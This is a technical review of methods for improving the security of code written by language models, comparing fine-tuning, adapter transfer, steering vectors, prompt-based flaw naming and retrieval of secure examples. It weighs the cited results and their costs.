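### Training on another model's mistakes

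Reused examples may miss the flaws the new model tends to produce. Suppose that in `find_user`, Llama gives the quotation mark that starts the vulnerable query a probability of 0.6, and Qwen gives it 0.02. With SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss, the gradient on that token's logit would be 30 times as large for Llama as for Qwen. If Qwen's weakness is instead writing user input into logs, training on the `find_user` pair would not address it.

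ProSec avoids this problem by collecting mistakes from the model it will train. Xu, Su and colleagues never trained one model on another's mistakes, so their results don't show how much it matters that the mistakes come from the model being trained. In their closest comparison, which used equal numbers of ProSec and SafeCoder pairs, ProSec's did slightly better. But SafeCoder's pairs come mostly from human repairs and cover different flaws, which could explain some or all of the difference.

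SecCoderX incidentally tested data reuse by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on pairs built from CodeLlama's mistakes. Qwen's scores for secure, working code fell, but CodeLlama's fell by slightly more in relative terms. Using another model's pairs therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for Qwen's losses, although a comparison between two different models is weak evidence.

A team can also reuse only the requests from ProSec. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them, so the new model could answer the same requests and provide its own examples of mistakes. This takes computing time and an analyser.

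### Learning from a teacher in another family

A student model can learn from a teacher model in a different family. In DiSCo, examples from GPT-4o helped students from four other families, and in SecPI, examples from DeepSeek R1 helped models based on Qwen and Llama.

Neither result shows whether a teacher from the student's own family would have worked better. DiSCo used only one teacher. Three of SecPI's four students, all but QwQ, had already been trained on R1's outputs before their security training, so R1 was not an entirely unrelated teacher for them.

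Wang, Mündler and colleagues varied the teacher for two SecPI students, QwQ 32B and Qwen 32B-D. The table gives joint rates on CWEval and the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Teacher | QwQ, CWEval | QwQ, LiveCodeBench | Qwen 32B-D, CWEval | Qwen 32B-D, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 59.4% | 46.9% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.2% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 56.8% | 55.8% | 54.2% | 46.8% |
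| Qwen 32B-D | 48.2% | 57.9% | 47.6% | 55.3% |

The choice of teacher mattered much more than whether a student trained on its own examples. QwQ's examples raised both students' joint rates by 7 to 9 points, while Qwen 32B-D's raised neither by a full point. On average, the two models gained only about one point more from their own examples than from each other's.

The results also help explain why QwQ gained twice as much as Qwen 32B-D from R1's examples. With QwQ as the teacher, the two students gained about the same amount. Qwen 32B-D gained no more from R1's examples than from QwQ's, perhaps because it had already learned much of what R1 could teach it. However, each figure comes from one training run, and the table contradicts the paper's statement that Qwen 32B-D improved on LiveCodeBench with all three teachers.

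Both students are Qwen models, and the teachers differ in strength, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of family either. A better design would use two equally strong teachers, one from Qwen and one from Llama, and have each teach one Qwen student and one Llama student. If family matters, each student should gain more from its own family's teacher.

### Why an adapter fits only its own model

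LoRA adds the product *BA* to a weight matrix *W*, so *BA* must have the same shape as *W*. The table shows the shapes for the query matrix in a model's attention layers, with an adapter of rank 16.

| Part | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 |
| *W* | 4,096 × 4,096 | 3,584 × 3,584 |
| *B* | 4,096 × 16 | 3,584 × 16 |
| *A* | 16 × 4,096 | 16 × 3,584 |
| Ten learned prompt vectors | 10 × 4,096 | 10 × 3,584 |

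Llama's *BA* has 4,096 rows and Qwen's *W* has 3,584, so the two matrices can't be added. Learned prompt vectors have the same problem, because each must be the same length as the model's ordinary token vectors.

An adapter may not work in another model even if its matrices have the right shapes. Mistral 7B's query matrices are the same size as those of Llama 3.1 8B, so a Llama adapter for them would load into Mistral without an error. But the two models learned separately how to represent information. Suppose each model marked user text with two numbers, (1, 0) in Llama and (0, 1) in Mistral. An adapter whose *A* is (1, 0) picks out the first number, which is 1 in Llama and 0 in Mistral. In Mistral, it would therefore not respond to user text, but to whatever else the first number represents. Real models spread such information over thousands of numbers, but the same problem arises.

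Two general methods try to get around this. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of the old and new models' weight matrices, without data or further training. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, 2024) trains a new adapter on synthetic data that imitates the original training data, so the new model still needs a training run. Both report success across model families on other kinds of task, which doesn't guarantee that a secure coding practice such as escaping HTML would transfer.

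Another way is to leave the trained parameters in their own model and combine only the outputs. CoSec does this with a small security model that checks each token a larger model proposes. CoSec rejects the token if the larger model gives it too low a probability compared with the probability the small model gives its own choice. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, used CoSec's released 350-million-parameter CodeGen model to guide four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. On average, 33.3% of the resulting programs were safe, compared with 33.9% when the prompt asked for secure code instead. The three model families divide text into different tokens, which makes such a check harder and may be one reason it failed.

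### Moving a correction between two Qwen models

A single direction in a model's internal values is a smaller thing to transfer between models. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, found such directions using SVEN's pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. For each type of flaw, they ran 50 to 150 programs through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token, a vector of *d* numbers. They trained a linear probe, a classifier with a 2 × *d* weight matrix, to distinguish secure from vulnerable code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe was right 79% of the time, while the model itself was right 49% of the time when asked directly, no better than guessing.

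The team tried several ways of turning this information into a correction. The simplest subtracts the average hidden state of vulnerable programs from that of secure ones. Another uses the probe's weights to find the most direct route across the boundary between the two classes. As the model writes, the probes check the hidden state *s* before each token:

```
for each flaw j that its probe detects in s:
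    s = s + α(t) · correction_j
```

The factor α(t) shrinks as the answer gets longer, to stop the corrections from building up. Without it, the model's HumanEval score fell from 79.9% to 69.6%.

On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using a small neural network to compute the correction raised the secure rate by 8.9 points and the HumanEval score by 1.3. The probe-based correction raised them by 7.5 and 2.1 points. The paper highlights the 8.9-point security gain and the 2.1-point HumanEval gain together, although they come from different versions of the method. On the 3B and 14B models, no version improved security by more than 1.2 points.

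Yu and colleagues tested transfer by applying the probe-based corrections from Qwen2.5-Coder to Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size. The two sets of models belong to the same family and have the same architecture and hidden size, so the test does not cover transfer across families or sizes.

| Size | Secure rate, Coder with its own corrections | Secure rate, Instruct with Coder's corrections | The same, corrections reversed | HumanEval, Instruct |
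|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 83.8% → 83.3% | 75.3% → 78.0% | 71.2% | 54.0% → 54.7% |
| 7B | 76.8% → 84.3% | 76.8% → 77.1% | 76.3% | 69.6% → 65.8% |
| 14B | 87.8% → 87.5% | 63.6% → 58.2% | 53.5% | 74.5% → 72.7% |

According to the paper's introduction, the correction vectors often transfer, but only the 3B result supports this. There, applying the corrections made the code more secure and reversing them made it less secure, as expected if the models share a direction. At 14B, the code became less secure whether the corrections were applied or reversed, so they probably just disrupted the model. At 7B, the corrections worked well in the original model but had almost no effect in the other. The two 7B models also have identical starting rates, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

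Yu and colleagues tested transfer only with corrections that use directions taken from a probe. Corrections that use differences between averages might transfer better, since *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) found that they always improved security more than the probe directions did.

### Recomputing the direction for each model

A newer method reuses the same examples across models and recomputes a direction in each model's hidden states, without training the model's weights. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) made 48,000 pairs of insecure and repaired programs in four languages, covering ten mistakes in the use of cryptography, such as short keys and predictable random numbers. They ran the pairs through five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In each model, they subtracted the insecure program's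 average hidden state from the secure program's, scaled all the differences to the same length, and looked for one direction that the repairs had in common.

Adding this direction while the model wrote code raised the secure rate by 5.3 to 15.0 points, depending on the model. It also helped with types of mistakes that the team had not used to compute the direction.

In all five models, repairs of the same mistake in different languages pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69), while repairs of different mistakes in one language were almost unrelated (0.10 to 0.13). This shared pattern suggests that converting vectors between families might work, if researchers can find how the models' coordinates correspond. It doesn't guarantee that a vector from one model will work in another without conversion.

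### Naming the likely flaws in the prompt

Xu, Wu and colleagues argue against training because each new model family needs its own fine-tuning run. In their method, BRACE, a language model (here Gemma 4 31B) reads the task and names a few CWEs that the solution might contain. BRACE looks these up in the official list and adds their descriptions and defences to the prompt. Because the analysis of a task is text, a team can store it and use it with any model, including closed ones.

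BRACE and fine-tuning were compared on four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using CyberNative, a set of C++, Java and Python tasks. Fine-tuning with SVEN, GoodVibe and LoRA used other examples from the same dataset, while SafeCoder used its own data. GoodVibe updates only the parts of a model that seem most relevant to security.

| Method | Average share of programs judged safe |
|---|---|
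| A request for secure code | 33.9% |
| SafeCoder | 43.1% |
| GoodVibe | 58.0% |
| SVEN | 64.0% |
| LoRA | 67.8% |
| BRACE | 91.2% |

Naming the right flaws accounts for much of the gain. The average fell to 44.2% when the prompt contained randomly chosen CWEs, but was still 88.0% when it contained only the names and numbers of the selected CWEs. These small models had evidently learned many of the defences already.

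The table is weaker evidence about working code. The judge was a small Qwen model trained to classify CyberNative programs, and its labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 142 generated programs. Some tasks also specify an unsafe function such as `strcpy`, so a model has to depart from the request to score well. BRACE's prompt encourages this because it includes an instruction to avoid the listed flaws.

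BRACE also improved results on tests that run the code, but Xu, Wu and colleagues did not include the fine-tuned models in those tests. On CWEval, the share of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was both working and secure rose from 49.7% to 69.6%, averaged over six models. On BaxBench tasks in three languages, Gemma 4 31B's rate of producing code that was both working and secure in a single attempt rose from 33.8% to 42.2%, although its rate of producing working code fell by about 4 points.

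SecPI provides a better comparison between prompting and training because it ran the same models on the same tests. The table gives joint rates for untrained models with SecPI's instruction in the prompt and for trained models without it.

| Model | CWEval, prompted | CWEval, trained | BaxBench, prompted | BaxBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 60.7% | 62.2% | 18.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 48.1% | 54.1% | 16.5% | 17.3% |
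| Qwen 14B-D | 32.9% | 37.1% | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 70B-D | 46.7% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

Training did better than putting the instruction in the prompt in seven of the eight comparisons, though often by a small margin. Some of the advantage came from using R1's answers. When QwQ was trained on its own answers instead, its joint rate on CWEval was 56.8%, lower than with the instruction in the prompt.

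### Showing the model a secure example

In *SecCoder*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) put a secure program in the prompt instead of a warning. (SecCoder is a separate method from SecCoderX.) A retrieval model with 1.5 billion parameters turns the request and each of 596 secure functions into vectors, and SecCoder picks the function whose vector is closest to the request's. In one case, the task was to read a file chosen by the user. SecCoder retrieved a function that called `safe_join`, which blocks path traversal, and the code model used the same call.

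The method raised the secure rate of all five models tested, which came from three families, by 4 to 17 percentage points, with an average of 12. However, it can make a model's code less secure on some tasks. CodeGen-6.1B's secure rate rose from 51% to 100% on one SQL injection task but fell from 100% to 78% on a task that needs an array bounds check.

Zhang and colleagues report that SecCoder beat SVEN by an average of 7.2 points on unseen tasks. That comparison is unfair to SVEN, because the researchers removed the tested flaws from its training data while SecCoder's store of examples covered them. The store came from SVEN's original training set, so a fairer comparison is with a SVEN prefix trained on that set. On the same 18 scenarios, a retrieved example raised CodeGen-2.7B's secure rate from 59.3% to 72.8%, while the SVEN prefix raised it to 92.3%. Training on the data seems to have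 helped much more than retrieving examples from it, though training also used the vulnerable versions of the code.

SecCoder lets a team respond to a newly discovered flaw by adding one secure function to the store, and every model that uses the store benefits at once. It also works alongside training, as adding a retrieved example to SVEN-trained models made their code even more secure. As with SVEN, the security tests did not check whether the programs worked.

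### Paying once or paying per request

Fine-tuning costs more at the start, while guidance in the prompt costs more with each request:

| Method | Work for each new model | Effect on generation time |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Train a prefix | 14–24% longer than the original model |
| SecVecCoder | Train secure and vulnerable copies, then combine their weight changes | Within 0.6% of the original model on average |
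| BRACE, stored analysis | None | 46–87% longer than a plain request for secure code |
| BRACE, new analysis | None | About twice as long as a plain request for secure code |

Zhang and colleagues don't report running times for SecCoder, but it has to search its store and process a longer prompt.

If each request costs one cent and the cost is proportional to generation time, BRACE with a stored analysis adds about 0.5 to 0.9 cents per request. A $100 training run, which is enough for SecPI, would then pay for itself after roughly 11,000 to 22,000 requests, or more if the trained model wrote longer reasoning, as SecPI's may. A team that changes models every few months has to pay for training each time, and one that uses a closed model may not be able to train it.

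Simply asking the strongest models for secure code may achieve most of the possible improvement in security. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberNative. Asking for secure code raised the share of programs judged safe from 21.8% to 84.3%, and BRACE raised it to 95.4%.
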